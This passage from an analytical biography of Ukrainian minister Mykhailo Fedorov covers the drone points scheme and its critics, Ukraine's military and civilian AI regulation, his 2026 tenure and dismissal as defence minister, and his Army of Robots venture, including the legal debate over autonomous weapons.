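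These before-and-after figures don't isolate the effect of the points, because other conditions also changed. Ukraine had more drones, and Russia was sending more men forward on foot, where drones could find them. The scheme also gave crews a reason to film and report kills that might otherwise have gone unrecorded. A proper test would compare targets whose value rose with similar targets whose value stayed the same, but Fedorov did not offer such a comparison.

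The participation figures also seem inconsistent. The Guardian says the number of units taking part rose from 95 in August 2025 to 400, but Fedorov had told the BBC in July that 90–95% of fighting units had joined. The August figure probably counts only units that had signed up to the new version with the online shop.

The scheme is easier to defend as a source of information. Commanders have reasons to exaggerate their successes, and the founder of one drone unit told Shuster that video checks stopped them from doing so. The footage also shows which drones work, and where. Fedorov could use it to buy better equipment even if the points didn't motivate anyone.

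### Killing as a game

Critics have argued that the scheme makes killing too much like a video game. Gyunduz Mamedov, a former prosecutor who advises the armed forces on the ethics of drone warfare, told Shuster, "We want our people to come back from the war as human beings". He worried that new systems could make the war feel less real. A psychologist in one drone unit said that pilots rarely showed signs of trauma, because what they did was "more abstract to them". This may mean that distance protects them, or that the war has come to feel less real to them, as Mamedov feared.

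When Barker asked Fedorov whether the scheme was dehumanising, he shrugged and said, "What is inhumane is starting a full-scale war in the 21st century." He told The Guardian that setting the values was now "pretty much emotionless", like technical work, because Russian soldiers who were not stopped would go on to kill civilians. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Ukraine should not kill Russian soldiers at all, but not to Mamedov, who accepted the need to fight and was asking what this way of fighting would do to Ukrainians.

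The scheme may also distort military priorities. Al-Majdalani cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Crews might chase high-scoring targets that make little difference to the battle, or waste drones on something another team has already hit. A soldier called Dymytro told the BBC that units deliberately attacked disabled vehicles for extra points and spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. A drone commander with the call sign Stun admitted to Barker that his team had argued with others over who hit a vehicle first.

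Other commanders play this down. Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads the Achilles regiment, said his crews followed orders to hit low-value targets when a battle required it. Another commander said competition stopped as soon as the Russians attacked. Both had benefited from the scheme, so they are not neutral, and Dymytro's complaint is only one soldier's account. Nobody has published figures on how often crews waste drones for points.

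Fedorov responded to the distortion problem by adjusting the tariff and rewarding more kinds of work. This helps with jobs the scheme had ignored, such as reconnaissance, but it does not stop two crews competing for the same tank. Giving the most drones to the units that score highest also creates what Fedorov approvingly called a "self-reinforcing cycle". A unit that starts with few drones, or holds a quiet but important part of the front, could therefore fall further behind through no fault of its own. Ordinary procurement continues alongside the shop, which limits the damage.

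Some of the best units stayed out at first for other reasons. Pavlo Yelizarov, the commander of Lasar's Group, said a professional army should have its own ways to judge strikes and distribute drones, without a game designed by civilians. He also thought it dangerous to collect so much sensitive data in one place and publish rankings that showed Russia which units to attack. The rankings leaked, and later appeared on Brave1's website. Lasar's Group joined anyway at the end of 2024 and regularly ranked near the top.

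The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), written by a US Army law professor, concludes that the scheme does not appear to break the laws of war, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets and the points do not encourage killing those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. It also quotes a British military manual that forbids rewards for killing enemies in general but allows them for capturing enemies unharmed. Under that stricter rule, the 12 points for a dead soldier would be a problem, but the 120 for a prisoner would not. The video archive could also help prosecutors if crews committed war crimes.

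### AI policy and autonomous drones

Fedorov moved quickly to encourage AI but regulated it slowly. His Ministry of Digital Transformation had used image recognition to identify Russian looters, as well as dead soldiers in more than 300 photographs. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine*, the ministry's October 2023 announcement of a roadmap for regulation, he said AI was already helping to track Russian troops, shoot down missiles and guide drones. Under the roadmap, the ministry would start with voluntary codes of conduct and guidelines so that companies could prepare, and Ukraine would later pass a law modelled on the EU's AI Act.

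The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*, published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation in June 2024, ruled out mandatory regulation for two to three years. In the meantime, companies would get a "sandbox" for testing products under supervision, a method for assessing effects on human rights, and tools for labelling AI. Existing laws, including those on personal data, would still apply. Legislation would follow in a second stage, to protect people from harms such as discrimination by automated systems and to help Ukraine join the EU.

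None of this applied to weapons. "The defence sector remains unregulated," Fedorov wrote in his foreword, adding that Ukraine should not limit military AI but introduce more of it. The paper argued that Ukraine would put itself at a disadvantage by restricting its own military AI, because Russia would not do the same, and that only an international convention with proper oversight could make military AI responsible. The EU's act also exempts defence, and the laws of war apply to any weapon, with or without AI. But the argument about Russia would justify delaying national rules for as long as Russia refused to adopt any, even for weapons that Ukraine had its own reasons to restrict.

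In autumn 2025, Fedorov told The Guardian that the points scheme rewarded units for using drones in which AI recommended targets and steered the last moments of flight. This guidance helps when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and a person can still decide whether to attack. Shuster found that some units were also experimenting with systems that could decide when to fire. Fedorov said that "a kill is a kill," and strikes by these systems could earn points too.

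The company that makes the Vampire drone was more cautious. Its developer said the company had the technology for fully autonomous targeting but had not yet given it to the units that bought the drone, because it first needed a reliable way to prevent errors. He asked who would be responsible if such a drone killed civilians. Fedorov's remark does not address that question. His ministry had declined to regulate military AI, so manufacturers partly decided how much control to hand over to it.

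He also became less enthusiastic about copying the EU's rules for civilian AI. In his 2024 foreword he had said "identical legal regimes" would attract investment. A year later, according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025), he said Ukraine's AI market was not developed enough to need such strict regulation, though businesses needed some legal framework. But his ministry kept preparing for the EU's rules, and that October it began a series of workshops on adapting Ukrainian law, with more than 150 participants.

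By the end of 2025 Ukraine had AI guidelines and other voluntary measures, but no AI law. In June 2026 the digital ministry announced that it was moving from self-regulation to drafting a law in line with EU rules, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). A parliamentary working group had only just held its first meeting on the bill. By then Fedorov had been Minister of Defence for five months.

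## Defence minister, dismissal and the robotics venture, 2026

Zelensky offered Fedorov the defence ministry on 2 January 2026, but parliament approved him only at the second attempt. On 13 January he got 206 of the 226 votes he needed, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian parliament votes to accept resignations of senior ministers* (2026) reports. The next day he got 277, with none against, nine abstentions and 32 deputies not voting, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian parliament appoints Mykhailo Fedorov as defense minister*.

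Before the second vote, he told deputies he was inheriting "minus 300 billion" hryvnias (about $7 billion), two million Ukrainians wanted for evading mobilisation, and 200,000 soldiers absent without leave. Interfax-Ukraine's *Currently 2 mln Ukrainians 'wanted' by Defense Ministry, 200,000 soldiers AWOL* quotes the speech. Prosecutors' records make the last figure plausible. Kyiv Post reported that they had opened 235,646 cases for absence without leave and 53,954 for desertion between January 2022 and September 2025, and some of those soldiers will have returned since. The two million figure is the ministry's own count of people it was looking for, not of proven draft dodgers.

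"We cannot fight a war with new technologies but an old organizational structure," he said in the same speech, according to the Associated Press article *Ukraine's new defense minister reveals scale of desertions* (2026). Babel's *Mykhailo Fedorov appointed Minister of Defense of Ukraine* reports that he promised an audit of the recruitment centres and wanted Ukraine to become the first country to use AI to predict and stop enemy attacks.

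### Audits and tenders

Fedorov began with a large audit of the ministry. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), The Economist reported that the audit found about $7.2 billion (roughly 300 billion hryvnias) of overspending and that Fedorov put officials through lie detector tests. But he had already given parliament the 300 billion figure on the day of his appointment, before he could have ordered an audit, so his auditors could hardly have discovered the shortfall, though they may have confirmed or explained it. The overspending also doesn't prove theft, since an army at war may need more than its budget allows.

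His best-known result in procurement was a lower price for artillery shells. In May the Defence Procurement Agency, which buys weapons for the ministry, signed the largest artillery contract in its history, with six makers of 155mm shells. The ministry said competition had saved more than 16%, enough to buy tens of thousands of extra shells. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's defense minister explained how the country buys weapons* (2026) notes that the ministry did not publish the unit price or the number of losing bidders. The saving is also measured against the tender's starting price, so a high starting price would have produced a large saving even if the final price was not especially low.

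Fedorov gave more detail on 16 July, the day after his dismissal. He said one company had campaigned against competitive bidding, then joined the tender late and cut its price by $1,000 a shell once it realised the tender would go ahead. This would be better evidence than the 16%, because it compares the same seller's price before and after, but he didn't name the company and nobody outside the ministry can check the story. Some of the secrecy is justified, because Russia could attack any factory that Ukraine identified.

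The public tenders often seem to have attracted little competition. StateWatch, a think tank that monitors defence contracts, examined all 99 tenders that the agency published in March, worth about 15 billion hryvnias ($340 million). They had an average of 1.6 bidders, and most had only one, though drone tenders attracted more.

Fedorov also changed how the ministry chose drones. *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026), an analysis for the Warsaw think tank OSW, reports that from March the General Staff could set technical requirements but could no longer ask for a particular product or manufacturer. According to Fedorov, only a fifth of drone purchases then went through tenders, and the rest went to the manufacturers whose drones ranked highest on battlefield data. This rewards drones that work, but a new manufacturer with a better design has no combat record to be ranked on.

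Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's ousted defense minister took drone contracts away from the generals* (2026) names Fire Point among the old suppliers that lost guaranteed business. Fire Point's drones carry out roughly 60% of Ukraine's long-range strikes inside Russia. The article also notes that Fedorov had staffed the ministry with his own people.

The army's Logistics Forces command made a different complaint, that the ministry presented tenders and signed contracts as if they were deliveries. A spokesperson called this "pure PR", and the command gave the example of grenade launcher rounds made in 1984. The complaint is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it either, because more than 90% of Ukraine's military procurement is secret.

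### Starlink, the A1 centre and soldiers' pay

Four years after asking Musk to send Starlink terminals to Ukraine, Fedorov persuaded him to switch off terminals that Russian troops were using, according to Michigan Public's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026). Under the new system, only terminals on an approved list could connect. This works better than a list of banned terminals, which Russia could get round by buying new ones, although legitimate users have to get their terminals approved. Of all Fedorov's measures as minister, this one relied least on the General Staff, but it did rely on Musk.

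In April the ministry opened the A1 Defence AI Centre with support from the British government. The centre is meant to bring AI into military work and speed up battlefield decisions, according to Glavnoe's *Fedorov announces launch of "A1" center*. OECD's *Ukraine Launches Defense AI Center "A1" to Integrate AI in Military Operations* (2026) lists battlefield analysis, autonomous drones and robots among the centre's subjects. Both sources describe plans, and Fedorov was out of office three months after the centre opened.

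A package on soldiers' pay and fixed-term contracts followed in June. Mobilised soldiers did not know when they could go home, which made service harder to accept. But RUSI's *The Dismissal of Ukraine's Defence Minister*, by the British military analyst Jack Watling, suggests that recruitment was only part of the problem. Fedorov had found that the existing system took in more than enough people. Only a minority of them reached combat units each month because of poor training, bad personnel management and corruption. To fix that, he had to change how the army treated its recruits, which required the agreement of its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi.

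### The conflict with Syrskyi

Watling gives the fullest account of the disagreement between Fedorov and Syrskyi. Fedorov's review of Ukraine's 120 brigades concluded that about a sixth kept performing badly because of poor leadership. He wanted to merge these and move their soldiers to better-led units, but Syrskyi set up three new brigades. Fedorov also wanted each army corps to have its brigades next to one another, so that they could share equipment and relieve each other's soldiers, but Syrskyi split several of the best units between opposite ends of the front. The inspector general of the armed forces had concluded that soldiers should rotate in less than 40 days, yet some were staying in the combat area for up to 200.

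The final break between Fedorov and the military leadership was over who should get people and equipment. Fedorov's team tried to direct them to commanders who used technology to fight with fewer losses. According to Watling, the military leadership gave priority to the 425th Assault Regiment, which kept making infantry attacks with heavy losses, and took supporting equipment away from the commanders Fedorov wanted to help.

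Syrskyi thought the ministry should have been buying weapons, but was instead bypassing generals to command individual units. His objection had merit, because an army in which the minister decides which brigades deserve soldiers has two chains of command, and a commander who disagrees with one can appeal to the other. Nieczypor reports that critics also objected to Fedorov's wish to judge operations purely on data from systems such as DELTA, because the data left out the particular conditions of each battle. According to bne IntelliNews' *Radical reformer but hated by the military*, some generals compared him to Robert McNamara, the former Ford executive who as US defence secretary tried to manage the Vietnam War by statistics.

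Watling sides with Fedorov on the principle. The president and parliament had appointed Fedorov to carry out reforms, and Watling argues that generals who refuse to follow a minister's policy undermine civilian control of the army. The argument is convincing on recruitment and the overall structure of the forces, but weaker on where to put a particular brigade, which most armies would leave to a general.

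Syrskyi replied more mildly in a column on 20 July, saying he had regarded the relationship as professional despite their disagreements and denying that he opposed drones. "Ukraine is greater than Fedorov, Syrskyi, or any one of us," he wrote, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Syrskyi denies rift with Defense Minister Fedorov amid reports of tensions*. He also alleged that someone had reallocated money meant for soldiers' pay, creating the risk of a shortfall in the second half of the year. The Public's *Syrsky replied to Fedorov* notes that he produced no documents to support the allegation and that the ministry had not officially responded.

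### The dismissal of 15 July

Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko resigned at Zelensky's request, and the whole cabinet lost office when parliament accepted her resignation on 14 July. Zelensky could therefore remove Fedorov without a separate parliamentary vote by leaving him out of the next government, and he announced on 15 July that he would. *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up* (Livingstone, 2026) summarises Fedorov's farewell post, which listed 22 achievements and three unfinished goals: restructuring the ministry to NATO standards, moving all procurement to tenders and building a "culture of accountability for decisions".

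At a press conference the next day, Fedorov accused Syrskyi of blocking reform. He said that "instead of figuring out how to defeat Russia asymmetrically", the general had "figured out how to divide the country". Zelensky, who spoke beside the British prime minister the same day, said Fedorov and Syrskyi could not work together unless he mediated. He said he had wanted unity but they had not found it, and that this was "not only their problem, but mine as well".

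Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian news site, reconstructed a closed meeting between Zelensky and his party's deputies from the accounts of people in the room. Zelensky reportedly told them that Fedorov had not delivered the mobilisation reform he had promised, and that both men should go but he could not remove them at the same time. Fedorov had listed draft reform among his achievements in his farewell post. The June package was only weeks old, so there was little evidence of how it was working.

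The Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that Fedorov had repeatedly blocked attempts to steer contracts to favoured companies. Nieczypor thinks this was the main reason for the dismissal, but he also believes Zelensky wanted to get rid of a rival. In a June poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, 50% of respondents trusted Fedorov and 21% did not, which put him ahead of the president.

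Zelensky had reportedly asked Fedorov to become prime minister that same week, and Fedorov had refused because he wanted to finish his work at the defence ministry. If so, the rivalry theory looks weaker, because the premiership would have made Fedorov more prominent. The offer would be equally consistent with a wish to move him away from the generals or from the contracts. The contracts theory relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that a supplier or an official got Zelensky to act.

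Fedorov's quarrel with Syrskyi is the best-supported explanation for his dismissal, because both Zelensky and Fedorov described it. The Irish Times' *Zelenskiy's government plunged into turmoil by defence minister's firing* (2026) reports that Fedorov and Syrskyi had each asked the president to fire the other. The quarrel explains why Zelensky had to remove one of them, but not why he chose Fedorov.

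### The protests and the replacement of both men

Protests broke out in 17 cities on 16 July. Some signs read "They removed the auditor, not the thieves". OSW estimates that the crowds in Kyiv and elsewhere numbered from several thousand to more than 10,000, and says their main demands were Fedorov's return and Syrskyi's dismissal. According to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Fedorov Turns Down Zelensky's Offer*, Fedorov said people had come out because they feared for the reforms, not to support him personally.

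Pavlo Yelizarov resigned as deputy commander of the air force and called Fedorov's dismissal "a great blow to the country's defense capability". His support carries more weight than that of Fedorov's own advisers because he had at first kept his drone unit out of Fedorov's points scheme.

On 21 July, after consulting many of the army's senior commanders, Zelensky replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi. The next day he replaced the chief of the General Staff. Fedorov had asked for both dismissals while he was minister. Michigan Public's *Ukraine overhauls its military top brass for the fight against Russia* (2026) reports that he welcomed Drapatyi as a "new hope". Syrskyi defended his record, saying among other things that Ukrainian forces had retaken 743 square kilometres.

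Zelensky did not give Fedorov his job back. Fedorov had already refused to stay on as a presidential adviser, and he later turned down other posts, mostly in military technology, saying he would return only as defence minister. Yevhen Khmara, a career security service officer who had been involved in long-range strikes on Russia, had been running the ministry since July. Parliament confirmed him on 19 August with 312 votes, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Parliament votes through Yevhen Khmara to succeed Fedorov as defense minister* (2026).

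### Corruption, elections and "slowly losing"

By then Fedorov was openly challenging the president. In mid-August he called on Ukraine to prepare for elections, which are illegal under martial law. An official in Zelensky's office said the idea showed "a complete lack of realism". In a television interview released on 22 August, Fedorov said the supposed obstacles to elections were largely "myths" and would not say whether he would run (Basmat, 2026, *Fedorov decries corruption in Defense Ministry, doubles down on calls for elections*). But it would be difficult to arrange voting for soldiers at the front and millions of refugees.

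In the same interview he said that hundreds of people connected with the defence ministry had got used to making money from the state budget. He named none of them, but promised that Ukrainians would learn the names from law enforcement and the press. He had made a similar accusation in June, while still minister, when he said that "entire clans" had been sitting in the ministry, UNITED24 Media reported.

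The timing of Fedorov's campaign made it more dangerous for Zelensky. That month, anti-corruption investigators raided the deputy head of the presidential administration, Iryna Mudra, over an alleged scheme to launder $3.4 million and use it to bail out a former energy minister. Zelensky sacked her, according to The Irish Times' *Zelenskiy sacks top aide but corruption allegations persist* (2026). Jarábik (2026) argues in *As a Former Defense Minister Revolts in Ukraine, Is Zelensky's System Fracturing?* that the greater threat to the president came from the combination of Fedorov's campaign and the investigations.

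On 25 August Reuters published an interview in which Fedorov said that "it looks as though we're gradually, slowly losing" the war. He blamed corruption, slow adoption of technology and the lack of an overall plan, and said the state worked at "5% effectiveness". Zelensky's office replied that Fedorov had spoken positively about the war while minister, according to Meduza's *Ousted Ukrainian Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukraine is 'slowly losing'* (2026).

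The reply was fair. In July Watling still thought that Ukraine was putting Russia under immense pressure, and Fedorov's supporters credited him with helping to create it. His more specific argument, that Ukraine had technology that could stop the Russians but no strategy for using it, is compatible with both statements. The 5% figure is not a measurement, and Fedorov had been a minister in that state for almost seven years.

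### The Army of Robots

Fedorov accepted an advisory role with Italy's defence minister. At the end of August he travelled to the United States to meet donors and technology executives, and announced a fund for defence start-ups. It would focus on battlefield robots, interceptor drones and cheap missiles with AI, according to Tech.eu's *Former Ukraine defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov plans new defence tech investment fund* (2026). Days later he said he was starting his own company. One of its first investors was Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, the American data analysis company whose software Ukraine uses in the war.

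Fedorov presented the Army of Robots on 26 September at IT Arena, a technology conference in Lviv. He told the audience that Ukraine needed a "new Manhattan Project", then played an AI-generated film of humanoid and crab-like machines crossing a front line. The tasks shown in the film are still too complicated for the robots Ukraine has, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*. Fedorov described the initiative as an "ecosystem" that would invest in companies, run its own projects and test the results with the army. He did not say which organisation was behind it, and his press team did not answer Farrell's question about this, according to *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026).

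He set a deadline of late September 2027, a year away, for an assault on an enemy position without any infantry. Reports differ on his six-month target, due in late March. Livingstone reports it as getting humanoid-like robots onto the battlefield, which a robot that only carried ammunition would meet. Farrell, citing Ukrainian journalists at the presentation, reports it as the first killing of a Russian soldier by a humanoid robot.

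The planned robots would carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded, clear mines and hold positions. Fedorov wants them to cost $10,000 to $20,000 each and thinks Ukraine needs tens of thousands, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*. Even 50,000 at the higher price would cost $1 billion, about 2% of what Ukraine is spending on weapons and equipment this year, so the army could afford them if anyone could build a useful one at that price.

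Two months before the launch, Amir (2026) argued in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* that cost and technical limits favoured much simpler machines on wheels. Ground robots already deliver supplies and collect casualties in places where drones make driving close to suicidal, but Farrell notes that people almost always steer them, usually over Starlink. They also need people nearby to recharge, reload and repair them. Even after the best-known attacks by ground robots alone, the army did not count a position as taken until soldiers had walked into it. To meet the one-year target, machines would therefore have to hold ground as well as shoot.

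Fedorov has continued to support autonomous weapons since leaving office. He told Reuters that AI-controlled drones could help turn the war in Ukraine's favour, and *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports his view that the country's strategy of drones and robots will outlast his dismissal. The voiceover in the Lviv film was more reassuring, saying that "people control the systems from a safe distance". But if jamming cuts the link, the robot must stop or operate without human control.

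Ukraine may already have gone further with drones. In *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert cites reports that in June, while Fedorov was minister, Hornet drones picked out and struck targets on Russian supply routes through Mariupol without human intervention. He treats this as a warning for arms control. The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

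The legal objection is stronger for robots that replace infantry than for drones that hit supply routes, because infantry have to recognise when an enemy is surrendering. A lorry on a military road is fairly easy to classify. In a trench, a robot would have to distinguish a man reaching for his rifle from one raising his hands, and a mistake would raise the same question of responsibility that worried the Vampire drone's developer. An operator watching through a camera can make that judgement, though not always well. An assault without infantry would also need a way to take prisoners.
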